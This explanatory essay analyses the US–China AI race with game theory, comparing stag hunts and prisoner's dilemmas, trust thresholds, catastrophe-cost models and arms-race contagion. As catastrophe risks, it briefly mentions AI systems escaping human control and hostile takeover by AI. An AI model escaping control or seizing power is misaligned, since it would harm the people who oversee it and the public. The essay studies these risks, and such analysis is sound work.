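# AI race and restraint as self-fulfilling outcomes: beliefs, stag hunts and US–China competition

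## The stag hunt and the trust it requires

In an AI race, states or companies develop artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as they can, and accept more risk than they otherwise would, in order to lead or avoid falling behind. The most important such race is between the United States and China. People in both countries have warned that advanced AI could be very dangerous, yet both countries keep building it. Their governments may not believe the warnings. Another possible explanation is that each state would prefer that both hold back, but neither wants to hold back alone, and each expects the other to race. In that case the race is self-fulfilling, because the expectation of a race causes it.

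Public statements from late 2026 are at least consistent with this. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reported that US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China. In November President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping and said afterwards that the two agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), describes an article from the same week in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI might threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down. These statements don't show what either government would do if it were confident that the other would hold back.

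For a state, racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting the added risk. A racing state might cut short the safety tests before a release, or let AI systems design their successors before anyone understands the current ones. Restraint means holding development to a pace or limit that the state would exceed if it expected its rival to race. It can stop short of a halt, as with a cap on the computing power used for training or a waiting period before each much stronger model. A state that moves slowly only because it lacks chips is not showing restraint, since its pace does not depend on what it expects of its rival.

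### Rousseau's hunters and Jervis's states

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. They call such a situation a game and describe it by listing the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number representing how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered. In the simplest model of an AI race, two states each choose between racing and restraint without first seeing the other's choice. A Nash equilibrium (or just "equilibrium") is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, though the outcome can still be bad for every player.

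The stag hunt, the game in which both players like mutual restraint best, takes its name from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Some men are hunting a deer, and each knows that he must stay at his post if they are to catch it. When a hare passes within reach of one of them, he chases it without hesitation, and his companions lose their deer. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt* (2001), notes that Rousseau left several details unspecified, including how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer. Skyrms gives two hunters payoffs of 4 for a share of the deer, 3 for a hare, and 0 for hunting deer alone. With these payoffs, each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other hunts. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, where the worst outcome for each is to row while the other sits still.

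The political scientist Robert Jervis brought the story into the study of war and peace. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) addresses a problem that arises because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. In his comparison, catching the stag stands for cooperation and disarmament. Each state's first choice is for everyone to disarm. Its second choice is to be armed while the others are not, its third is an arms competition, and its last is to be disarmed while the others are armed.

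States with these preferences may still end up arming. Jervis gives several reasons why a hunter might doubt his companions even though they all want the stag. One of them might not understand the situation, might lose control at the sight of a rabbit, or might suspect that somebody else is unreliable. If he voices that suspicion, the others have more reason to expect him to leave. Jervis also describes how such fears build into a spiral of arming. Unlike the hunters, states also face the difficulty that a government that sincerely favours restraint today cannot bind its successors to it.

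### Two equilibria

The table below puts numbers on Jervis's ranking. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

| | **B holds back** | **B races** |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The four payoffs, labeled with their conventional letters, are R = 4 for mutual restraint, T = 3 for racing against a restrained rival, P = 2 for mutual racing, and S = 0 for restraint against a rival that races. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the United States or China.

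A scheme in *The Hobbesian Trap*, by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2011), makes the payoffs easier to interpret. In this example, mutual restraint yields 4. Racing subtracts 2, counting both money and the danger from a state's own hurried systems. A lead over a restrained rival adds 1, and falling behind a racing rival subtracts 4. Racing alone therefore yields 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, racing against a racer yields 4 − 2 = 2, and holding back against a racer yields 4 − 4 = 0. Baliga and Sjöström associate the gain from being ahead with greed and the loss from being behind with fear. The game is a stag hunt when the amount subtracted for racing is greater than that gain and smaller than that loss, as it is here.

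If both states are holding back, a state that switches to racing lowers its own payoff from 4 to 3. If both are racing, a state that switches to holding back lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. Neither state has a reason to switch in either case, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint. The other two cells, in which only one state races, are unstable because the restrained state would gain 2 by racing and the racer would gain 1 by holding back.

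So the payoffs do not determine the outcome. Two pairs of states with the same interests could end up in different equilibria because they expected different things. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) compares this to a bank run. A depositor who doesn't need his money right away will leave it in the bank if he thinks others will do the same, but will rush to withdraw it if he thinks they are about to withdraw theirs.

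### The trust threshold

How confident does a state need to be in its rival before restraint is the better choice? Let p be the probability that it assigns to the rival's restraint. Its expected payoffs, with the numbers from the table, are:

- Restraint: pR + (1 − p)S = 4p
- Racing: pT + (1 − p)P = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means when p is at least 2/3. With letters in place of numbers, the condition is p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S), and solving for p gives the trust threshold:

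**p\* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))**

In the formula, R − T is what a state loses if it races when its rival would have held back (1 here), and P − S is what it loses if it holds back when its rival races (2 here). Because the loss from misplaced trust is twice the loss from misplaced suspicion, the state needs odds of at least two to one that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Even a state that sees a 60 percent chance of restraint does better to race, with an expected payoff of 2.6 rather than 2.4.

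*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) derives the same condition in terms of mistrust. In its model, a rival may be of a bad type that always takes the aggressive action. With the payoffs above, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium only if each state puts the chance that its rival is of this type at 1/3 or less. If State A's mistrust of State B is above this limit, A will race, and B will anticipate this and race as well, even if B is peaceable and nobody doubts A's good intentions. Two states that trust each other enough for restraint may still race, because racing remains the best reply to a rival that is expected to race.

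Jervis says cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises, when T or P falls, or when each side more strongly expects the other to cooperate, which matches the formula. With the numbers in the table, moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

Jervis thought S mattered most of the four. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions greatly. Likewise, if S in the table were −10 instead of 0, the threshold would be 12/13, or about 92 percent. Jervis's Cold War example is the argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought America had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe. Because they disagreed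 about S, the two camps could have recommended opposite policies even if they had agreed on exactly how likely the Soviets were to build the bomb.

### When trust makes no difference

Suppose T is 5 instead of 3 and the other payoffs stay the same. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, the value of a lead rises from 1 to 3 and now exceeds the cost of racing. The expected payoff of racing becomes 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, while restraint still yields 4p. Racing is better by 2 − p, which is always at least 1. The threshold formula now gives 2, which is higher than any probability can be.

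This game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and both players get 2 instead of the 4 they would get from mutual restraint. Skyrms (2024) makes the same change to the stag hunt by supposing that a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. In Jervis's terms, the players now have an offensive reason to defect as well as a defensive one. A state in a stag hunt races because it fears being left behind, so a convincing assurance that its rival will hold back would stop it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state given the same assurance would still race, because it gains more by racing against a restrained rival than by holding back too.

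The two games differ in whether R or T is larger, but R is easy to leave out of the analysis. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covers the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built, or both built, and concludes that the advantage lay with building. It omits the case in which neither built. Without that case, we cannot tell whether Britain was in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. An AI strategy that compares only an American lead, a Chinese lead and a close race similarly omits the case in which neither country races.

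Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms considers a prisoner's dilemma with a 60 percent chance of continuing after each round, in which each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. The expected total payoffs are 7.5 for mutual cooperation, 7 for defecting against a cooperator, 5 for mutual defection and 4 for cooperating with a defector. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt, and the trust threshold is again 2/3. The prospect of future rounds removes the temptation to defect against a cooperator, but each player still has to trust the other to cooperate.

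Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "security dilemma" for the coordination game, but note that some authors use it for games of the prisoner's dilemma type. A writer who calls AI competition a security dilemma may therefore mean either kind of game. Whether AI competition has the payoffs of a stag hunt is a separate question.

### Why the worse equilibrium can be the safer bet

Many game theorists have expected two states to choose mutual restraint if both prefer it and both know that they do. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, trace to the strategist Thomas Schelling the argument that players who know they would talk each other into the better equilibrium if they could communicate should be able to reach it without communicating. Baliga and Sjöström say it is unclear why rational players could not refrain from arming if the payoffs of a stag hunt are common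 knowledge.

Van Damme and Carlsson object that the argument comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when a theory of individual choice ought to explain how they come to do so. They also describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. But accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 percent sure the other person will accept, and van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even if they could talk beforehand.

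John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's concept of risk dominance captures this hesitation. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to choose either. In the table above, such a player has an expected payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so mutual racing is risk dominant. The same is true whenever the trust threshold is above 1/2. A state with no idea what its rival will do then has a reason to race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint.

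Risk dominance is a yes-or-no property, so it does not capture large differences in how fragile restraint is. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) compares two stag hunts that differ only in the payoff to a player who hunts stag alone, which is −1 in one game and −100 in the other. In the first game, hunting stag is worthwhile as long as the chance that the other player hunts hare is no more than 2/3. In the second, the limit is about 2 percent. For the table above, it is 1/3, or 1 − p\*. These figures assume that players care only about average payoffs, and Dal Bó and colleagues note that the limit is lower for players who dislike risk. A cautious government would therefore need more trust than the formula implies.

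A rational player's choice depends on what it believes about the other player, so risk dominance does not imply that the states will race. Harsanyi and Selten themselves gave priority to the equilibrium that is better for everyone when it differed from the risk-dominant one, although van Damme and Carlsson remark that Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification for this was questionable. If two players are already hunting hare, each has to change its mind about the other before they can hunt stag together, and Skyrms observes that the usual theory of rational choice does not explain how or why that would happen.

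## Which game AI competition is

A race can be self-fulfilling only if a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in a stag hunt. Whatever it expects, a state does best to race in a prisoner's dilemma and to hold back under some other payoffs. Which game AI competition is depends mainly on how much a state would gain by leading, how much it would lose by falling behind, and how much a catastrophe would harm both sides.

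### The cost of a catastrophe

Suppose that if both states hold back, AI advances slowly and safely, which is worth 4 to each. If only one races, it wins, which is worth 10 to the winner and −10 to the loser. If both race, each is equally likely to win. But racing can also cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of human control over AI systems. In that case nobody enjoys a prize and each side loses L, whichever of them was at fault. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if one state races and 15 percent if both do. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the earlier table. They give the following expected payoffs:

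- Mutual restraint: R = 4
- Racing alone: T = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1L = 9 − 0.1L
- Holding back alone: S = 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1L = −9 − 0.1L
- Mutual racing: P = 0.85 × 0 − 0.15L = −0.15L

Against a restrained rival, racing is better when 9 − 0.1L > 4, that is, when L < 50. Against a racing rival, racing is better when −0.15L > −9 − 0.1L, that is, when L < 180. The table shows the results for several values of L, with the trust threshold p\* where it applies.

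| L | T | S | P | Game | p\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | −11 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma | – |
| 60 | 3 | −15 | −9 | Stag hunt | 0.86 |
| 100 | −1 | −19 | −15 | Stag hunt | 0.44 |
| 150 | −6 | −24 | −22.5 | Stag hunt | 0.13 |
| 200 | −11 | −29 | −30 | Restraint is always best | – |

So the worse the catastrophe would be, the less each side has to trust the other before restraint is its better choice. Once L passes about 93, the threshold is below 1/2 and mutual restraint is risk dominant.

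A state that expects a catastrophe to bring a loss (L) of 100 would still race against a racing rival, because the rival has already created most of the danger. Joining the race adds only 5 percentage points to the risk, while holding back means certain defeat if no catastrophe occurs. If a mutual race carried a 30 percent risk instead of 15, no value of L would produce a stag hunt. With L above 50, restraint would be best whatever the rival did. With L between 45 and 50, the game would be chicken, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

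With L at 100, raising the value of winning from 10 to 16 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone is then worth 4.4, more than the 4 from restraint. Doubling the loss from losing does not change the value of racing alone, so the game is still a stag hunt, but the trust threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.64. If restraint meant a complete halt, worth 0 instead of 4, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma until L reached 90, and at L = 100 the threshold would be 0.8.

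### Two formal models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research institute RAND, models a race between two countries to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. Each has an even chance of being first if they choose the same pace; otherwise, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than 1/2. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

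Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whether or not its rival accelerates, so the gain before counting the risk is g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). If g is greater than the catastrophe cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If g is less than c, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and both countries prefer restraint. Despite the report's title, its model yields a prisoner's dilemma only in the first case, and Abraham and colleagues do not estimate which case holds. With their payoffs, the trust threshold is p\* = g/c. For example, if the catastrophe cost is twice the gain from accelerating, a country needs to believe its rival is at least 50% likely to hold back.

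In this model, restraint is never the best response to a rival that accelerates, however large c is, as long as accelerating improves a country's chance of being first. This is because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is already accelerating adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change. In the worked example above, by contrast, a second racer adds 5 percentage points of risk, which is why restraint is the best choice at very high values of L.

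They also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until it does. Restraint can then be an equilibrium even if g is greater than c. Suppose that g exceeds c by 1, that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and that each country sticks to one pace. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if a country earns at least 0.11 more per round when both hold back than it would by accelerating alone. This condition is hard to meet if faster development also brings in more money before AGI arrives.

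The two countries start level in both versions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a frontrunner and a laggard to a model of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Each state either pauses or races. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with 15 percent probability, and a winner that paused causes none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and each side loses C in a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes all. The parameter σ is technological uncertainty. When it is low, a small lead or a burst of speed has a large effect on who wins.

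Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. A state then has two thresholds:

- It pauses if its rival pauses when C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1.
- It pauses even if its rival races when C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these become roughly 5.18q − 1 and 19.73q − 1. The laggard's rival is more likely to win, so both of the laggard's thresholds are higher than the frontrunner's. Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. The table shows the values of C that produce each world at three sizes of lead.

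| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Expectations determine the outcome only in the Trust world, which covers the widest range of conditions when the two states are evenly matched. With these parameters, it disappears once the frontrunner's chance of winning passes about 79 percent. If a catastrophe were twice as bad as a safe win is good, a frontrunner with an 88 percent chance would pause even if the laggard raced, because it would probably still win. The laggard would race anyway, because pausing would mean giving up its small chance of overtaking.

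The exact boundaries are sensitive to the model's assumptions. Doubling σ to 0.2 shrinks the Trust range for two level states from 1.6–8.9 to 0.8–2.2. The boundaries also depend on what a pause does. In this model, a pause removes the danger but one side still wins, so two level states that both pause in a winner-takes-all contest can each expect only half the value of a safe win. A pause that led to shared progress would be worth more, and a smaller catastrophe would be enough to make it stable.

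### Less formal arguments for the stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing. Each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They then revise three of the four numbers, though they warn that only the ranking should count.

First they lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of risks such as hostile takeover by AI systems, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, and damage to nuclear deterrence. This makes the race worse for both countries but leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Next they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others. Domination might require a very large lead, and rivals could narrow the lead by stealing the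 model or sabotaging data centers. Racing alone is now only as good as mutual restraint, but a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Finally they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because deterrence and cooperation would reduce the risks. In the final matrix, racing is the better choice only if the rival races.

The matrix depends heavily on the last revision, which counts the benefits of measures such as enforceable agreements and joint safety research as benefits of mutual restraint. Two suspicious states would first have to arrange those measures, so the matrix better describes the game they could create by cooperating than the one they would face with no prospect of an agreement. Although the matrix favors racing against a rival that races, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to, partly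 because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival.

They consider such certainty unrealistic anyway. They think the world was not yet in a race to AGI in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, talent still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. Racing could therefore be a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which one state's decision to race persuades the other that it must race too. In October 2026, they and a third author still judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

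*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) instead argues against racing from assumptions that supporters of a race accept. It grants that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed and rational and put their own survival first. On these assumptions, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's military could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, those in charge of the system would have enough power to overturn the country's political system. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they believed that others would. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

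In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, an essay for Fortune, the philosophers Babic and Wong (2026) argue that AI competition is a stag hunt because of the kind of good AI is. The owner of a model can exclude people from using it, as OpenAI did with users in China, but one country's use doesn't necessarily leave less for another. The "stag" is partly avoided mistakes, such as escalation by a country that overestimates a threat, and partly shared commercial gains. The argument fits ordinary AI products, especially models that anyone can download and run, but it fits military superiority poorly, because two rivals cannot both be superior to each other. Babic and Wong give reasons to think that cooperation is better than working separately, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. To show that the game is a stag hunt, they would also have to show that cooperation is better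 than leading alone.

### The temptation to win

That gap points to the general objection that the stag hunt leaves out the temptation to win. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security rather than dominance, so their states naturally prefer mutual restraint. Real governments may want to lead for its own sake. Their leaders may also have interests that their countries do not share. For example, a concentration of power that would be disastrous for a democracy might appeal to the people who would hold it. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party facing an election may make short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

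A stag hunt can include a large prize for winning. In the worked example, winning is worth 10 and mutual restraint only 4, yet the game is a stag hunt as long as L is between 50 and 180. The models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues also include a reward for the winner, and in both the danger outweighs that reward over some range of values. For the game to be a stag hunt, the temptation to race must be smaller than the expected loss from a catastrophe.

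Katzke and Futerman give a reason why the prize and the danger may grow together. They argue that superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if its capabilities rose too fast for other states to keep up, which is also when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest. In the worked example with L at 100, if winning is worth 20 instead of 10, racing alone yields 8 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of catastrophe from racing alone also doubles, to 20 percent, racing alone yields −4 and is no longer tempting. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent in their model, though they name a connection between them as a possible extension.

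This reply works only for a government that believes in the danger. If a government accepted that the first superintelligence would be decisive but was confident that its own engineers would keep control of it, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma for that government.

### When two states see different games

No state has been through a race to superintelligence, so states must estimate the payoffs that guide their choices. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, models each state as having its own estimates of AI's benefits and harms and of each side's chances of producing good or harmful AI. Depending on these estimates, the game can be a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma, chicken, or deadlock, in which both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. According to the essay, even the states would struggle to put numbers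 on these benefits, harms and chances.

Specialists disagree about how much a country would gain by winning the AI race. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country escape nuclear retaliation. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and isolate its systems from networks, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If Fearon is right, winning is worth less than many supporters of racing suppose. However, Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who takes this literally could be in a prisoner's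 dilemma even if a better-informed one would be in a stag hunt.

Rendall and colleagues point out that states may also disagree about who is ahead, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise. If each state in the worked example with L at 100 thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning a mutual race, they cannot both be right, but the trust threshold for each still rises from 0.44 to 0.60.

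Disagreement about the danger can rule out mutual restraint. Suppose State A accepts the risks in the worked example, while State B thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 3 percent if one state races and 5 percent if both do. With L at 100, A is in a stag hunt but B is in a prisoner's dilemma, because B values racing alone at 6.7, more than it values mutual restraint. If A knows B's estimates, it expects B to race and races too. To get mutual restraint, A would have to change B's estimate of the danger or of the prize, because B would race even if it were convinced of A's peaceful intentions.

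Conversely, if B accepts the original probabilities but puts its loss from a catastrophe at 200, it will hold back whatever A does. Once A knows this, A will hold back too, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium even though A's payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite warnings from researchers, American opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but it does not show how either government weighs a catastrophe against the value of a lead, and therefore which game each thinks it is in.

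## How a small chance of a hostile rival can start a race

Governments cannot see each other's payoffs, so a state with stag-hunt payoffs has to allow for some chance that its rival is a dominant-strategy type, which races regardless of what it expects others to do. Even a chance of a few percent, which seems too small to outweigh the benefits of mutual restraint, can in some circumstances lead both states to race. This is because each state must also consider that its rival has the same worry, and these worries can build on each other.

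Thomas Schelling described this kind of fear in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think that the man wants to shoot him, or that the man expects the burglar to shoot, and either thought is a reason to shoot first. Schelling asked whether such reasoning could have a "multiplier" effect, making a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself grow large enough to cause one.

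His first model has no such effect, and the danger either stays at its starting level or rises to certainty. Each player gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for attacking a player who holds back, −0.5 for holding back when attacked, and 0 if both attack. Each also has a known probability of attacking against his own interest, perhaps by accident. If this probability is 20 percent for both, a player who decides to hold back can expect 0.64 if the other decides the same, compared with 0.4 from a deliberate attack. Both therefore hold back, and the danger from each stays at 20 percent. If the probability is above 50 percent for either player, both choose to attack.

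Schelling did find a multiplier in a model with unreliable warning systems. A player who thinks an attack has become more likely will act on weaker evidence of one, so he is more likely to attack because of a false alarm. His opponent then has more to fear and will also act on weaker evidence. Schelling also imagined a committee whose members would vote to attack at different levels of danger. As the danger rose, so would the number of votes for an attack and the other side's fear.

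### Spirals and deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted a "spiral model" of conflict with the reasoning behind deterrence. MIT course notes titled *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarize the two. In a spiral, a state threatens or punishes its rival in the hope of better behavior, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes the rival again. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions with the same hope, but the rival takes them as weakness and demands more. The rival may then ignore the first state's warnings even when they are serious. Conciliation is therefore the better policy under the spiral model, and firmness is better under the deterrence model.

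Which advice is better depends on the rival. According to the notes, firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one. Concessions are more dangerous when they add to the rival's power, as a concession on advanced chips would if the rival could use them to race. A state therefore has to judge its rival's aims before choosing a policy. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) observes that both overestimating and underestimating hostility have led to war. He adds that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with all the records open. British policy before the First World War rested on a judgment of Germany's aims, and he thinks we still cannot be sure that judgment was correct.

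Jervis blamed spirals partly on misperception. Leaders underestimate how threatening their own conduct looks and assume the other side knows they mean no harm, so they mistake its fear for malice. His 1978 article on the security dilemma gives an example from before 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis remarks that the British often overlooked the threat their navy posed to German colonies and trade.

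Later work suggests that understanding each other's fears may not be enough for leaders to avoid spirals, as it would be if misperception were the only cause. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* treats spirals that stem from the security dilemma as a distinct type, in which a state knows what it is doing when it takes the measures that set off the conflict.

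*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) formally models how rational states can come to fear each other more. Each state in the model is either greedy or seeks only security, and either trusts or fears its rival. Neither state can observe the other's motives or level of fear. In one equilibrium, trusting states that seek only security do not build weapons, while greedy states and fearful ones do. A military build-up is therefore evidence of greed, but not proof.

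Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is greedy and an 80 percent chance that it seeks only security, split evenly between a fearful type and a trusting type. If the rival builds weapons, it cannot be the trusting type, so the chance that it is greedy rises to 20/60, or 33 percent. The state's increased suspicion is reasonable even if the rival is only afraid. In Kydd's model, a state can sometimes avoid causing such fears by not building weapons.

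### Arming against a rival whose costs are unknown

Kydd's states become more suspicious after they see a build-up. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström show that two states may both arm without having seen the other do anything. Their game has the same kind of payoffs as the first stag hunt table, but each state's cost of arming is now private. A state's payoffs are:

| | **Rival arms** | **Rival does not arm** |
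|---|---|---|
| **State arms** | −c | μ − c |
| **State does not arm** | −d | 0 |

The state's cost of arming is c, its gain from being the only one to arm is μ, and its loss from being unarmed against an armed rival is d. Both states know μ and d, but each knows only its own c, which is its type. The two costs come independently from the same distribution, and F(c) is the probability that a state's cost is c or less. The highest possible cost is below d, so every type would arm if it were sure that its rival would. Types with a cost below μ would arm whatever their rival did, so they are called dominant-strategy types. All others are in a stag hunt.

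Let p be the probability that the rival arms. (In the trust threshold, p was the probability that it holds back.) The expected payoffs are:

- Arming: p(−c) + (1 − p)(μ − c) = (1 − p)μ − c
- Not arming: −pd

Arming is at least as good when

**c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd**

The right-hand side is the expected benefit of arming. The state gains μ from a lead with probability 1 − p and avoids the loss d with probability p. Because d is larger than μ, the benefit grows as the rival becomes more likely to arm. If arming is worthwhile for one type, it is worthwhile for every type with a lower cost. In equilibrium, each state therefore has a cutoff and arms if its cost is below it.

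### The contagion step by step

Suppose that d = 10, μ = 0.5, and costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 8. The rule becomes c ≤ 0.5 + 9.5p. A state with a cost below 0.5 will arm even if it is sure that its rival will not. The probability of such a cost is 0.5/8, or about 6 percent, so each state knows that there is at least a 6 percent chance that its rival will arm. With p at that level, a state will arm if its cost is at most 1.09, which has a probability of about 14 percent. Each state can work this out too, so p must be at least 14 percent, and repeating the argument raises the minimum again.

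| Step | Chance that the rival arms | Highest cost at which arming pays | Share of types that arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.50 | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.09 | 14% |
| 3 | 14% | 1.80 | 22% |
| 4 | 22% | 2.64 | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 3.63 | 45% |
| 6 | 45% | 4.81 | 60% |
| 7 | 60% | 6.21 | 78% |
| 8 | 78% | 7.88 | 98% |
| 9 | 98% | above 8 | 100% |

The reasoning in the table ends with every type arming, which is the only equilibrium. There is an 88 percent chance that neither state is a dominant-strategy type, so most of the resulting arms races are between two states that both want mutual restraint. Even two states with a cost of 7 each will arm. If both states' costs were public, mutual restraint would be risk dominant, and each state would hold back if it saw a 32 percent chance that its rival would too. But the reasoning in the table reduces that chance to zero.

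The steps in the table are steps in the two governments' reasoning, before either has acted. A state with a cost of 4, the average, decides to arm only at the sixth step, so it must reason through all six and expect its rival to reason through nearly as many. If governments reason through only two or three steps, most types of state will hold back.

The contagion keeps going because each step adds more types than the one before. When the chance that the rival arms rises by 1 percentage point, the highest cost at which arming is worthwhile rises by 0.095, so another 1.19 percent of types arm. The number of dominant-strategy types therefore hardly matters, as long as there are some. If μ were 0.01, only one type in 800 would arm regardless of what the rival does, but the contagion would still reach everyone, in 24 steps instead of nine. If μ were zero, nothing would set off the contagion, and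 mutual restraint would be an equilibrium.

Baliga and Sjöström give a general test, the multiplier condition, for whether a contagion reaches every type:

**F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c**

To see why it works, suppose the contagion stopped at a type with cost c, so that only types with lower costs armed. This type would meet an armed rival with probability F(c), so its expected loss from not arming would be F(c)d. If that loss is at least c, it justifies arming by itself, and the small chance of a lead makes arming strictly better. This type would therefore arm too, so the contagion cannot have stopped there. In the uniform example, F(c)d is 10c/8, which is never less than c.

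Their Theorem 1 shows that if the multiplier condition holds, then for any μ above zero the only equilibrium is one in which every type arms. If the condition fails, then for a small enough μ there is also an equilibrium in which some types do not arm.

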